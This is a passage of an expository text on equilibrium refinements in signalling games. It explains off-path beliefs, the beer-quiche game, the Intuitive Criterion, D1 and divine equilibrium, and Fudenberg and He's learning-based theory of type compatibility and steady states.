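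The gap comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each type's prior by the probability that she sends the signal, then rescales the products to sum to one. If no type ever sends the signal, every product is zero, and rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero. Assuming that the signal is very rare doesn't settle what the receiver should believe. Suppose there are two equally common types. If two in a thousand high types and one in a thousand low types send the signal, the receiver should believe that the sender is a high type with probability 2/3. If the numbers are reversed, the probability is 1/3. Replacing "thousand" with "million" changes neither answer. The belief depends on how often one type sends the signal relative to the other, and an equilibrium in which nobody sends it doesn't determine that ratio.

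### Two equilibria that look wrong

Fudenberg and He use a small game to show how much can depend on such a belief. A sender is a high or a low type with equal probability and chooses between Out and In. Out ends the game, and both players get 0. After In, the receiver chooses Up or Down, with these payoffs (the sender's first):

| After In | Up | Down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High type | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
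| Low type | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

If the receiver thinks that a sender who plays In is a high type with probability p, his expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from Up and 0 from Down, so he prefers Up if p is above 1/3. In one equilibrium both types play In. The receiver then keeps his prior of 1/2 and plays Up, which gives the high type 2, the low type 1 and the receiver 0.5 on average.

In the other equilibrium, both types play Out because the receiver would answer In with Down. Everyone gets 0. To respond this way, the receiver must believe that a sender who plays In is a high type with probability at most 1/3. This belief is odd because it treats In as evidence that the sender is a low type, even though In is worth exactly 1 more to the high type than to the low type, whatever the receiver does.

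The best-known example of this kind is Cho and Kreps's beer-quiche game of 1987. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. She chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and a receiver who sees her choice decides whether to fight her. A strong sender gets a payoff of 1 from beer, and a weak one gets 1 from quiche. Either type gets 2 more if the receiver leaves her alone. The receiver gets 1 if he fights a weak sender or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise, so he is willing to fight only if the sender is weak with probability at least 1/2.

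| | Beer, fight | Beer, leave alone | Quiche, fight | Quiche, leave alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Weak | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

The types cannot separate. If only weak senders had quiche, the receiver would fight anyone who had it, and a weak sender would do better to switch to beer. The game has a pooling equilibrium in which both types have beer, and another in which both have quiche. In the second, the receiver leaves everyone alone because nine senders in ten are strong. A strong sender gets 2 and would rather have beer, but the receiver would fight anyone who drank it, which would leave her with 1. He is willing to fight only if he thinks a beer drinker is weak with probability at least 1/2, even though only one sender in ten is weak and strong senders prefer beer.

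### Three tests for off-path beliefs

In the 1980s game theorists developed several tests to exclude equilibria of this kind. Each test compares the types' equilibrium payoffs with what they could get by sending an off-path signal, then restricts what the receiver may believe on seeing that signal based on which types could gain.

The *Intuitive Criterion*, which Cho and Kreps formalised, excludes only types who cannot gain by sending a signal that no type sends in equilibrium. The receiver must give probability zero to any type who would get less than her equilibrium payoff from the signal, even if he chose the response she liked best among those that are optimal for him under some belief. The equilibrium fails if some other type would then be sure to gain by sending the signal, whichever best response he made to beliefs that exclude those types.

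When both types have quiche, a weak sender gets 3. Beer could give her at most 2, so the receiver must conclude that anyone who has beer is strong and not fight her. A strong sender would then get 3 from beer instead of 2 from quiche, so the equilibrium fails. The equilibrium in which both types have beer passes, because a strong sender gets 3 there and could get at most 2 from quiche. The receiver can therefore assume that anyone who has quiche is weak and fight her, which gives weak senders a reason to choose beer.

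According to Noldeke and van Damme (1990), Cho and Kreps also applied the criterion to their version of Spence's model and found that only one equilibrium is "intuitive", the separating one that is best for the workers. With Spence's numbers, high types get y* = 1 of education in that equilibrium. Low types would not get more than that even for a wage of 2, so employers should assume that anyone with slightly more is a high type, and high types have no reason to get 1.8. The criterion also rules out pooling. If nobody gets any education and everyone earns 1.5, a low type would not get 0.6 of education even for a wage of 2, since she would keep only 1.4 after the cost of the education. A high type would keep 1.7, so she can prove her type by getting 0.6.

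However, "Both Out" passes the Intuitive Criterion. Up is a best response if the receiver believes that he faces a high type, and it would give the low type a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Since the low type could gain from In, the receiver may still believe that In comes from her and play Down.

The *D1* test, also from Cho and Kreps, compares how easily each type could gain from sending a signal. If every response that would make type B at least willing to send it would make type A strictly prefer to send it, the receiver must give B probability zero after seeing the signal. Let q be the probability that he answers In with Up. The high type's expected payoff from In is 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2, so she gains if q is above 1/2. The low type's is 4q − 3, so she gains only if q is above 3/4. Any q that makes the low type willing to play In therefore makes the high type strictly prefer it, and under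 D1 the receiver must be certain that In comes from a high type. He then plays Up, so the high type deviates and "both Out" fails.

*Divine equilibrium*, introduced by Banks and Sobel (1987), is a weaker refinement than D1. The receiver need not rule out the less eager type, B, but after the signal the odds of A against B must be at least as high as under the prior. In the In/Out game the prior odds are even, so after In the receiver must assign a probability of at least 1/2 to the high type. That is above 1/3, so he plays Up and "both Out" fails again. The result depends on the prior. If only one sender in five were a high type, the receiver could keep his belief at 0.2 and play Down, so "both Out" would be divine but would still fail D1.

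Banks and Sobel worked out the idea using lawsuits. In an example from Banks (1986), *Signaling Games*, a defendant knows whether she was negligent and offers the plaintiff 3 or 5 to settle. If he refuses, the court finds out the truth. An innocent defendant then loses 6 in costs and the plaintiff gets nothing, while a negligent defendant loses 11 and the plaintiff gets 5. With equal numbers of each type, there is an equilibrium in which all defendants offer 5, because the plaintiff would see an offer of 3 as a sign of negligence and refuse it. But an innocent defendant would gain from offering 3 if the probability of acceptance were above 1/3. A negligent defendant would need a probability above 3/4, because she loses more in court. An offer of 3 should therefore, if anything, make the plaintiff think innocence more likely, so the equilibrium is not divine.

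### Reading a deviation that should not occur

A sender who knows she is in the "both Out" equilibrium knows that the receiver answers In with Down. Playing In would lower her payoff by 2 or 3, so neither type has a reason to do it. If the receiver sees In anyway, he could conclude that the sender slipped or misunderstood the game, and the payoffs do not show which type is more prone to that. The tests assume instead that she deviated on purpose and expects him to work out why. Cho and Kreps imagined her explaining why in a speech. A strong sender with a beer could point out that no weak sender would gain by having one, so the receiver should leave her alone. Wolitzky reports an objection, known as the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make such speeches, the speeches and the conclusions people draw from them should be part of the game.

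Kreps and Sobel mention the related problem that the tests use the payoffs of the equilibrium they call into question. In the beer-quiche game, the argument that weak senders would never have beer assumes that they get 3 from quiche. Suppose receivers accept the argument and strong senders switch to beer. Everyone who still has quiche is then weak, so receivers fight them, and a weak sender gets 1. She would now rather have beer too, which would give her 2 as long as receivers left beer drinkers alone, so beer no longer proves that a sender is strong. The conclusion survives in this game, but for a different reason from the one the test gave. Strong senders are so common that receivers still leave beer drinkers alone when everyone has beer.

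The tests can also select an outcome that is hard to believe. Kreps and Sobel note that even if 99 per cent of used cars are sound, their owners must offer long warranties to set their cars apart from the other 1 per cent. In Spence's market, if 1 per cent of workers were low types and nobody signalled, everyone would earn 1.99. The Intuitive Criterion rejects this outcome and selects the one in which each high type spends 0.5 on education and keeps 1.5. If there were no low types, the high types could stop spending on education and earn 2.

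The usual theoretical defence of the three tests is strategic stability, a concept due to Kohlberg and Mertens. Roughly, a stable outcome survives, with small adjustments, every pattern of small mistakes by the players. In finite games, apart from exceptional cases, every equilibrium that fails one of the tests is unstable. "Both Out" would survive if low types chose In by mistake three times as often as high types, since the receiver would then be right to assign probability 1/4 to a high type. It is unstable because it would not survive the opposite pattern. Whether that is a good reason to reject it depends on which mistakes people actually make, and Banks and Sobel themselves doubted that everything stability implies is plausible.

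Other economists have changed the game so that the receiver no longer has to interpret an impossible event. Wolitzky describes a model by Denti in which the receiver pays a small cost to observe the signal. If everyone has quiche and he fights no one, he has no reason to pay. Without observing the signal, he cannot fight only the beer drinkers, so strong senders switch to beer. Fudenberg and He instead derive the receivers' beliefs from the senders' experiments, and they compare the types' payoffs to predict which types will try a signal more often.

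### Type compatibility

Let π be a strategy for the receiver, which specifies a response to every signal, possibly a mixed one. Write u(A, s, π) for type A's expected payoff when she sends s and the receiver follows π. Signal s is *more compatible* with type A than with type B if, for every π such that

u(B, s, π) ≥ u(B, s′, π) for every other signal s′,

it is also true that

u(A, s, π) > u(A, s′, π) for every other signal s′.

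In words, whenever s is one of B's best signals, it is A's only best signal against the same receiver. In the In/Out game, In is at least as good as Out for the low type if q is 3/4 or more. The high type then gets at least 1 from In and 0 from Out, so In is more compatible with the high type.

This reasoning resembles D1, but D1 compares the signal's payoff with what each type earns in a particular equilibrium, whereas the definition of compatibility compares it with what the other signals would earn against the same π. Compatibility also covers every π, including responses that D1 excludes because no belief would make them optimal for the receiver.

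Checking every π can be laborious. It is easier if the sender's payoff is *separable*, meaning that it is the sum of a part v(type, signal), which depends on her type and her signal, and a part z(action), which depends only on what the receiver does. Signal s is then more compatible with A than with B if

v(A, s) − v(B, s) > v(A, s′) − v(B, s′) for every other signal s′.

To prove this, suppose s is at least as good as s′ for B. Then v(B, s) plus the expected z after s is at least v(B, s′) plus the expected z after s′. Adding the inequality above replaces B with A on both sides and makes the comparison strict, so s is strictly better than s′ for A.

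The beer-quiche game is separable. The strong type's v minus the weak type's is 1 − 0 = 1 for beer and 0 − 1 = −1 for quiche, so beer is more compatible with the strong type. A direct check gives the same answer. A weak sender is willing to have beer only if it raises her chance of being left alone by at least 1/2, because avoiding a fight is worth 2 to her and the quiche she gives up is worth 1. A strong sender prefers beer unless it lowers that chance by 1/2 or more.

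*Supplement to "Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games"* (Fudenberg and He, 2018) gives a more general condition for payoffs that aren't separable. It is enough that A's smallest advantage over B at s, across all the receiver's actions, exceeds her largest advantage at any other signal. In the In/Out game, the high type's advantage is always 1 at In and 0 at Out. It is also enough for the condition to hold after all of one type's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, because this doesn't change her choices.

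Many pairs of types cannot be ranked by their compatibility with a given signal. Suppose workers in Spence's market can choose 0, 0.5 or 1 units of education, for which employers pay 1, 1.5 and 1.9. After the cost of education, a low type keeps 1, 1 and 0.9, so 0.5 units is tied for best. A high type keeps 1, 1.25 and 1.4, so she prefers 1 unit. The middle amount is therefore not more compatible with the high type. It is not more compatible with the low type either, because if employers paid 1, 1.3 and 1.3, a high type would choose it and a low type would not.

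Types can also be impossible to rank when there are only two signals and all types agree on which responses are better. In an example of Wolitzky's, a firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker. Not hiring pays 0, and hiring pays according to how hard the worker chooses to work:

| Firm's payoff from hiring | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
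| High quality | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium quality | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality | 4 | 1 | −1 |

If the worker is equally likely to make a medium or a low effort, the low-quality firm is just willing to hire, but the high-quality firm would lose 0.5 by hiring. If he makes a high effort with probability 0.2 and a low effort otherwise, the low-quality firm is again just willing to hire, but the medium-quality firm would lose 1.6. Hiring is therefore not more compatible with either of the better firms than with the low-quality one. The worker wants to match his effort to the firm's quality. There is an equilibrium in which no firm hires, because he would believe that any firm that hired him was low-quality and would make a low effort. This equilibrium passes D1 for much the same reason that hiring is not more compatible with the better firms.

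When two types can be ranked by their compatibility with a signal, the ranking limits what the receiver can believe after seeing that signal in equilibrium. Suppose s is more compatible with A than with B, and B sometimes sends it in a Nash equilibrium. Then s must be one of B's best signals, which makes it A's only best signal, so A always sends it. By Bayes' rule, seeing s cannot raise the odds of B relative to A above their prior level. In any equilibrium of the beer-quiche game in which someone has beer, the receiver must therefore believe that a beer drinker is strong with probability at least 0.9.

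This restriction fails to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone has quiche only because nobody has beer in it. If the receiver had to apply the same restriction after off-path signals, he would leave a beer drinker alone and answer In with Up, so both of the odd equilibria would disappear. The definition alone does not require this. It compares payoffs in a single encounter with a given receiver strategy, and does not involve time, learning or patience. Fudenberg and He connect it to all three by proving that it is equivalent to a ranking of Gittins indices.

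## Which types experiment with which signals

A type's best signal depends on how receivers respond, which a new sender can learn only by sending signals. In Fudenberg and He's model, a sender keeps the same type for life. Each period she sends one signal to a new random, anonymous receiver, sees the response and collects her payoff. She does not observe other senders' encounters or learn how a receiver would have responded to a different signal. Her effective discount factor is β = γδ, where δ is her discount factor and γ is her chance of surviving each period.

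The sender believes that receivers' behaviour is stationary, meaning that the responses to each signal are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution. This belief is reasonable in a large anonymous population, where her choices don't affect the responses she gets later. It would be naive in a small group, because receivers who remembered her would adjust to what she did.

### Why each signal is an arm

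Sending a signal gives the sender a payoff and some information about the responses to that signal, just as playing a bandit arm does. For the index theorem to apply, her beliefs about the other signals must not change. Fudenberg and He therefore assume that her prior beliefs about the responses to different signals are independent. In the beer-quiche game, a sender who has quiche learns nothing about how receivers treat people who have beer. Fudenberg and He (2017) explain in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* that independence is also why she has to choose between exploring and exploiting. If she could work out the response to beer from the response to quiche, she would never need to drink beer to learn about it.

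The constant survival probability also matters, because the index theorem fails if there is a known final period, as in earlier models by Fudenberg and David Levine. But a fixed lifetime might not change the sender's behaviour much. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) reports that with two arms and short horizons, an index strategy adapted to the horizon is almost indistinguishable from the optimal one. A sender whose type changed every period would face a harder problem, a restless bandit, because the value of every signal would change whether or not she sent it.

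Two types who send the same signal face the same mixture of responses and differ only in what each response is worth to them, so we can compare their indices.

### The In/Out game with learning

In the In/Out game, a sender who plays Out gets 0. A high-type sender who plays In gets 2 if the receiver plays Up and −2 if he plays Down, while a low-type sender gets 1 or −3. Suppose a new sender of either type assigns probability 0.1 to "receivers always play Up" and 0.9 to "receivers always play Down". One trial of In reveals which is true, so the best stopping rule is to stop playing In after a Down.

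At β = 0.9, Up forever takes 10 discounted periods and a single Down takes one, so her expected discounted time on In is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The high type's expected discounted payoff is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, and the low type's is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7. Dividing by 1.9 gives the indices in the middle row:

| β | Index of In, high type | Index of In, low type | Who tries In |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
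| 0 | −1.60 | −2.60 | neither |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.89 | high type only |
| 0.99 | 1.67 | 0.67 | both |

The high type tries In when β is above 0.89, and the low type when β is above 0.96. Between those values, only high types experiment. The two types' indices always differ by 1, because the high type gets 1 more in every period she chooses In.

The two-point belief only illustrates the calculation. Fudenberg and He's results about populations of senders assume priors with full support, such as a Beta prior on the chance of Up, which do not rule out any mixture of responses. The high type's payoff from In is 4 − 2 after Up and 0 − 2 after Down, so her index is 4G − 2, where G is the index of an arm that yields 1 for Up and 0 for Down. The low type's index is 4G − 3. The high type therefore sends In while G is above 0.5, and the low type while it is above 0.75.

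Suppose both types start from Beta(2, 1) with β = 0.9, and receivers always play Down. At first G is 0.80 and both types send In. For the low type this is a true experiment, since she expects to lose 0.33 on it today. After one Down, G is 0.63, so the low type switches to Out for good while the high type continues. After a second Down, G is 0.52 and the high type tries In once more. The third Down takes G below 0.5, and she switches to Out as well.

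### Reducing a stopping rule to one response

The index depends on a whole stream of future responses, while type compatibility concerns a single encounter. Fudenberg and He's Lemma 1 connects them. Take a signal s, a belief about the responses to it, and any stopping rule. For each response a, let D(a) be the expected discounted number of periods in which the sender sees a before she stops. Her expected discounted time is the sum of D(a) over all responses. If she is of type A, her expected discounted payoff is the sum of D(a) × u(A, s, a). Her average payoff per period is therefore

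the sum over all responses a of w(a) × u(A, s, a), where w(a) = D(a) / (the sum of D over all responses).

The weights w(a) are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they describe a mixed response. The sender's average payoff from following the stopping rule equals her expected payoff from sending s once to a receiver who uses this mixed response. The weights depend on her belief, the stopping rule and β, but not on her type, so two types who share all three can evaluate the signal against the same imaginary receiver.

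With the two-point belief and β = 0.9, D(Up) is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and D(Down) is 0.9, so the weight on Up is 1/1.9, or 0.526. If q is the probability of Up, the two types' payoffs from In in a single encounter are 4q − 2 and 4q − 3. Setting q = 0.526 again gives 0.11 and −0.89. The sender thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that receivers play Up, but she stays long only if they do, so Up accounts for more than half of her discounted time on In. At β = 0.99 it accounts for 92 per cent. Greater patience therefore has the same effect on her as a higher probability of Up in a single encounter.

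### Compatibility and the ranking of indices

By Fudenberg and He's Theorem 1, signal s is more compatible with type A than with type B if and only if, for every β below 1 and all beliefs that the two types share, s has the strictly highest index for A whenever it has the highest or joint-highest index for B.

This is hard to prove because the two types may have different optimal stopping rules. If a signal can bring three or more responses, the response that makes A give up on the signal may be the one B was hoping for. The proof deals with this by letting each type use the other's rule.

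Suppose that s is more compatible with A than with B, and that s has the highest index for B. Let π be the strategy in which the receiver responds to s with the mixed response obtained through Lemma 1 from B's best stopping rule for s. He responds to any other signal s′ with the one obtained in the same way from A's best stopping rule for s′.

- Against π, B gets exactly her index from s. From s′ she gets what A's rule would earn her, which is at most her own index for s′, and that is no higher than her index for s. So s is one of B's best signals against π.
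- By the definition of compatibility, s must then be A's only best signal against π.
- A gets exactly her index from s′. From s she gets what B's rule would earn her, which is at most her own index for s. Her index for s is therefore strictly higher than her index for s′.

Suppose that s is not more compatible with A. Then there is some π against which s is one of B's best signals but not A's only best one. Suppose also that β = 0 and that both types hold a belief under which the expected response to every signal is the one in π. A completely impatient sender's index is her expected payoff today, so s has the highest index for B but not the strictly highest for A. The ranking therefore fails for this belief and β, which completes the proof.

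The definition of compatibility has to cover every π, including responses that no sensible receiver would choose, because the mixed responses in the proof come from the sender's beliefs and stopping rules. A sender who does not know the receivers' payoffs may experiment in the hope of a response that the receivers would never give.

Fudenberg and He point out that the theorem also applies to taxes and subsidies. Suppose an official sees someone choose an arm in the first period and knows her payoffs, but not her beliefs or patience. The payoff changes that would certainly not have altered her choice are those that make the arm more compatible with the new payoffs than with the old. For example, suppose a low type has chosen In, and the official taxes her success by 0.1 and subsidises her failure by 1, so that In pays 0.9 or −2. In is then worth choosing when q is above 0.69, rather than above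 0.75, so she would still have chosen it whatever her beliefs and patience.

### When the types stop sharing beliefs

Theorem 1 compares types who hold the same beliefs, but new senders who start with a common prior may soon hold different ones. In the beer-quiche game, suppose that β is 0.9 and every new sender has a Beta(1, 1) prior on her chance of being left alone after each breakfast. The Gittins index for that prior is 0.703. Her favourite breakfast is worth 1 to her and being left alone is worth 2, so her index is 1 + 2 × 0.703 = 2.41 for her favourite and 1.41 for the other. A strong sender therefore has beer and a weak one has quiche, so they learn about different signals.

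If receivers fight everyone, a sender's index for her favourite breakfast is still slightly above 1.41 after five fights. After the sixth it falls to 1.36, and she tries the other breakfast. In the seventh period, therefore, the weak sender has beer and the strong sender has quiche. This shows that a type who is less compatible with a signal can send it in a period when the more compatible type does not. By then, however, the strong sender has already had beer six times.

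Lemma 2 generalises this observation to how often each type sends a signal. It assumes that the receivers' behaviour is fixed, at any π, that all new senders have the same prior and the same β, and that the mix of ages and experience in the population has settled down. If s is more compatible with A than with B, then on any given day the share of type-A senders who send s is at least as large as the share of type-B senders who do.

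The proof uses what Fudenberg and He call a *pre-programmed response path*, which gives each signal its own numbered list of responses. The nth time a sender uses a signal, she gets the nth response on its list, regardless of the period. Suppose a type A sender and a type B sender have identical lists. Once both have sent s four times, they have seen the same four responses to it and hold the same belief about it, even if they chose different signals in different periods.

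The claim is that A sends s for the first time no later than B does, and likewise for the second time and every later one. To prove it, Fudenberg and He show that when A sends s for the j-th time, she has sent each other signal no more often than B has when B sends s for the j-th time. Suppose this fails, and take the smallest j for which it does. Then before her j-th use of s, there is a first moment when A sends some other signal s′ once too often. Compare A just before that moment with B just before B's j-th use of s:

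- Each has sent s exactly j − 1 times. A cannot have gone over the limit any earlier, since the claim holds for smaller values of j.
- Each has sent s′ the same number of times.
- They therefore hold the same beliefs about s and about s′.

B is about to send s, so s has the highest index for B. By Theorem 1, if A held all of B's beliefs, her index for s would be strictly higher than her index for s′. A may have different beliefs about other signals, but these do not affect her indices for s and s′. She therefore cannot choose s′ at this moment, which contradicts the assumption that she does.

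A reaches each use of s no later than B does, and a sender is more likely to be alive in earlier periods, so s takes up at least as large a share of A's expected lifetime as of B's. This holds for any set of lists, and therefore on average when they are drawn at random.

The remaining step is to show that lists drawn at birth are equivalent to meeting a new random receiver each period. The original proof assumed this, and *Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and He 2017, revised 2019) gives the argument. Whatever a sender has seen so far, the next unused response on a signal's list is an independent draw from the receivers' mixture, and so is the response of the next receiver she meets. Each possible history therefore has the same probability in both cases.

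In the In/Out example with the Beta(2, 1) prior, if receivers always play Down, each low type sends In once and each high type sends it up to three times. If γ is 0.95, 5 per cent of senders are in their first period and 14 per cent are in their first three, so on any day 5 per cent of low types and 14 per cent of high types send In. Lemma 2 guarantees only that the share of high types sending In is at least as large as the share of low types. Both shares can be zero, as they are when β is 0 and new senders of both types expect Down.

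### What the types must have in common

Lemma 2 requires the two types to be equally patient, and the ranking can reverse if they are not. With the two-point belief, a high type with β = 0.8 has an index of −0.57 for In, while a low type with β = 0.99 has an index of 0.67. Only the low type experiments, though In is more compatible with the high type. If patience varies but is unrelated to type, Lemma 2 still holds on average, because it holds among the patient and among the impatient, and each group makes up the same share of both types. In Spence's market, however, the type is a worker's ability, which could plausibly be related to patience. If able workers are more patient, experiments separate the types more clearly, and if they are less patient, the separation may disappear or reverse.

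The ranking also depends on the types' priors. At β = 0.9, the high type tries In if she gives "always Up" a probability above 0.09, and the low type does so only if she gives it more than 0.23. Small differences in optimism therefore don't change the ranking in this game, but it reverses if high types start at 0.05 and low types at 0.3. In the supplement to their paper, Fudenberg and He prove that the result still holds if senders are born with different priors, as long as a sender's prior is independent of her type. They suspect that a stronger version of compatibility would be enough for priors that vary with type, but they have not been able to prove it. They consider equal priors and patience natural when people from one population take on roles at random, as in a laboratory experiment. Few of the usual examples of signalling fit this description, because their types are lasting traits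 such as ability or strength.

The supplement also allows some senders to learn from others. After each period, these social learners see how their own receiver and a few others would have responded to every signal. What they learn doesn't depend on the signal they send, so they never experiment and always choose the signal that looks best in the current period. Both types are equally likely to get any given information, so the definition of compatibility applies to them directly.

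*Player-Compatible Equilibrium* extends the ranking to senders who, instead of calculating Gittins indices, judge each signal by a fixed quantile of their belief about the response. Both types must use the same quantile and agree on which responses are better. In the In/Out game, suppose both types think that every value of q is equally likely and use the 70th percentile. They then act as if q were 0.7, which makes In worth 0.8 to the high type and −0.2 to the low type. The proof works for any rule that gives each signal a score based only on its own record, if the scores respect compatibility. It does not cover the behaviour of most of Hudja and Woods's subjects, who were reluctant to leave the box they had used last, because a score with that property depends on more than the box's own record.

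The assumption that beliefs are independent across signals is harder to drop. Suppose senders in the In/Out game have a third signal, Ask, and believe that receivers respond to Ask exactly as they respond to In. Ask gives the high type a payoff of −0.1 and the low type −5, whatever the response. It is always worse than Out in a single encounter, so In is still more compatible with the high type. Let β be 0.99 and keep the two-point belief. A high type expects a discounted total of 18.2 if she starts with In. If she starts with Ask and sends In only after seeing Up, she expects −0.1 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.7, so she starts with Ask. A low type expects 7.3 from starting with In and −5 + 0.99 × 10 = 4.9 from starting with Ask, so she starts with In. If receivers always play Down, every low type sends In once and no high type ever does.

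Fudenberg and He describe independence as a natural special case. It is plausible for beer and quiche, but less so for signals that come in degrees, such as years of education. A worker who has seen what employers pay for two years of college will have some idea of what they pay for three.

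## How senders' experiments shape receivers' beliefs

A receiver in Fudenberg and He's model has no reason to experiment, because he sees the sender's signal and later her type, whichever response he chooses. But if senders normally play Out, he sees In only when a sender tries it. His belief about In then depends on which types experiment and how often. Fudenberg and He introduce the idea with a three-agent version of the In/Out game.

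### Three agents who play for ever

The agents are a high-type sender, a low-type sender and a receiver. Each period, each sender chooses In or Out, and the receiver chooses one response, Up or Down, to use against anyone who plays In. He then sees what both senders did. A sender sees his response only if she played In. Each agent believes that the others act at random with fixed but unknown probabilities, and none tries to influence the others.

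In Fudenberg and He's numerical case, both senders start with the belief Beta(1, 1.1) about the chance that the receiver plays Up, so they think Down is slightly more likely. The receiver's initial belief about the chance that a sender plays In is Beta(1, 3) for the high type and Beta(3, 1) for the low type, which gives estimates of 1/4 and 3/4. He therefore thinks a sender who plays In is a high type with probability 1/4. He prefers Up only if that probability is above 1/3, so he begins with Down.

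If the discount factor δ is 0, the high type expects to lose 0.10 by playing In and the low type expects to lose 1.10. Both play Out, and because they learn nothing from it, they never switch. If δ is 0.92 or more, the high type ends up playing In and the receiver ends up playing Up.

At δ = 0.92 the low type still plays Out from the start, but the high type tries In and gets Down. After seeing the high type play In once and the low type play Out once, the receiver updates his estimates to 2/5 and 3/5. He now thinks that a sender who plays In is a high type with probability 0.4, so he switches to Up. The high type finds this out only if she tries In again. Her belief is now Beta(1, 2.1), and she plays In as long as its Gittins index is above 0.5. At δ = 0.92 the index is just above 0.5, so she tries again, gets Up and keeps playing In. At δ = 0.9 it is just below, so she switches to Out,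 even though the receiver would have played Up in that period.

Three observations extend the argument to other priors:

- The high type never gives up before the low type. As long as both play In they see the same responses and hold the same belief, and the high type's index is always 1 higher.
- The high type tries In as many times as we like, even if she always gets Down, provided δ is close enough to 1.
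- Once the high type has played In often enough, and the low type no more often, the receiver thinks that a sender who plays In is a high type with probability above 1/3.

The receiver learns most slowly when both types play In every time. After n periods his estimates are (1 + n)/(4 + n) and (3 + n)/(4 + n), so the probability of a high type is (1 + n)/(4 + 2n). This probability rises from 1/4 to 1/3 after one period and 3/8 after two, and tends to 1/2. A receiver with a stronger prior would take longer to change his mind, but a sufficiently patient high type would still be trying In when he did.

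The example has two weaknesses, both of which a large population removes. The agents believe that behaviour is constant when it changes markedly, and they never try to influence their opponents even though they meet the same ones every period.

### A population in a steady state

In the full model, senders and receivers meet at random in a large population, so nobody can influence their future partners. After each period, a fraction 1 − γ of each group dies, and the same number of inexperienced newcomers replace them. A receiver normally works out the sender's type from his own payoff. If he could observe neither her type nor his payoff, he might never correct a mistaken belief about her.

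If receivers' behaviour stays fixed while generations of senders live, learn and die, the share of each sender type that sends each signal eventually settles at a level that doesn't depend on where it started. Fudenberg and He call these long-run shares the *aggregate sender response*, and they define the *aggregate receiver response* in the same way with the roles reversed. A *steady state* is a pair of behaviours in which each is the aggregate response to the other. It resembles a Nash equilibrium, except that some agents in each group are still experimenting or mistaken. Individuals keep learning, but the knowledge lost when agents die exactly offsets what the living learn, so agents are right to believe that aggregate behaviour is constant. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one steady state exists.

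The steady state determines what receivers believe after a signal that nobody sends in the limit, which Bayes' rule alone cannot do. In the earlier example where low types try In once and high types up to three times, 5 per cent of low types and 14 per cent of high types play In on any day when γ is 0.95. If the two types are equally common, a receiver who knew these shares would believe with probability 0.74 that a sender who played In was a high type. If γ rises to 0.999 while the effective discount factor β stays at 0.9, the shares fall to 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, and the probability is 0.75. As γ approaches 1, the shares fall to zero, but the probability approaches 3/4.

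An actual receiver does not know the shares and has to learn them from his own matches. Over an average life he meets 1.5 high types and 0.5 low types who play In. These numbers stay the same however long people live, because In becomes rarer at the same rate as lives become longer. If the receiver starts with a strong belief that only low types play In, seeing In twice will not change it. Senders must therefore be patient enough to experiment more, because longer lives alone do not let him see In more often.

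### What impatient agents never find out

If lives become very long but δ stays fixed, agents learn the consequences of whatever they do often, but may still be wrong about signals they rarely or never send. Fudenberg and He prove that the outcome is then a version of *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which everyone chooses a best response to beliefs that are correct about what they regularly observe but may be wrong about the rest.

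Such an outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, a sender chooses between a safe signal that pays 0 and a risky one, to which receivers can respond with Left or Right. The receivers are indifferent between the two responses and always choose Left. The first type of sender gets −1 from Left and 2 from Right, while the second type gains from Left and loses from Right. All senders are completely impatient and start with a Beta(1, 3) belief about the probability of Left, which has a mean of 1/4.

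A new sender of the first type expects 1.25 from the risky signal, so she sends it. After k responses of Left she expects (5 − k)/(4 + k), which is zero after five and negative after six, and she then switches to the safe signal for good. The second type expects to lose from the risky signal, so she never sends it and never discovers that she would gain every time she did. When lives are long, almost all senders of both types choose the safe signal, although no single belief about the receivers would justify that choice for both types. The first type has learned that receivers play Left, while the second still believes that they will probably play Right.

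A patient sender of the second type would test her belief. Fudenberg and He use this idea to prove that outcomes must be Nash equilibria when agents are long-lived and patient, adapting a 1993 argument by Fudenberg and Levine. Suppose an outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. Some type then keeps sending her usual signal although she thinks there is an appreciable chance that another signal would give her a higher payoff. If she is patient, the chance to learn has value to her, because she could try the other signal for a while and switch back if it did worse. But someone who still chooses a signal after sending it many times has almost nothing left to learn from it, so the value of further learning must be close to zero for her, which is a contradiction.

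Receivers also choose a best response to signals that are never sent, because they never rule out any signal and so always have some belief about who might send it. But receivers with different experience can hold different beliefs about the same unsent signal, so their combined responses may form a mixture that no single belief would justify. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not allow such a mixture.

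### Long lives first, then patience

A pattern of play is *patiently stable* if it arises from two successive limits for at least one prior that meets the model's conditions. We first let γ approach 1 while holding δ constant, so that lives become very long. We then let δ approach 1, so that the agents become very patient.

The order matters because a sender's policy depends only on the product β = γδ, while the share of senders who are young depends on γ alone. Suppose that at β = 0.95 a sender experiments for her first 20 periods. If γ is 0.999 and δ is 0.95, about 2 per cent of senders are experimenting at any time. If γ is 0.95 and δ is almost 1, β is nearly the same but 64 per cent are experimenting. Most senders would then not be choosing the best signal given what they knew, and overall behaviour might be far from any Nash equilibrium.

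Taking the limit of long lives before the limit of patience avoids this problem. For any given δ, senders complete their useful experiments in a negligible part of their lives, so most senders at any time have stopped experimenting. Increasing patience afterwards leads to more experiments, but they still take up only a small part of each sender's life. Fudenberg and He do not know whether their results hold if the order of the limits is reversed.

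### How often a patient sender experiments

Fudenberg and He's Lemma 4 gives a minimum number of experiments. Suppose some response to signal s would give type A more than she gets in a given equilibrium. Choose any number N. If δ is close enough to 1, and γ is close enough to 1 for that δ, then in any steady state near the equilibrium the share of type-A senders who send s is at least

N(1 − γ).

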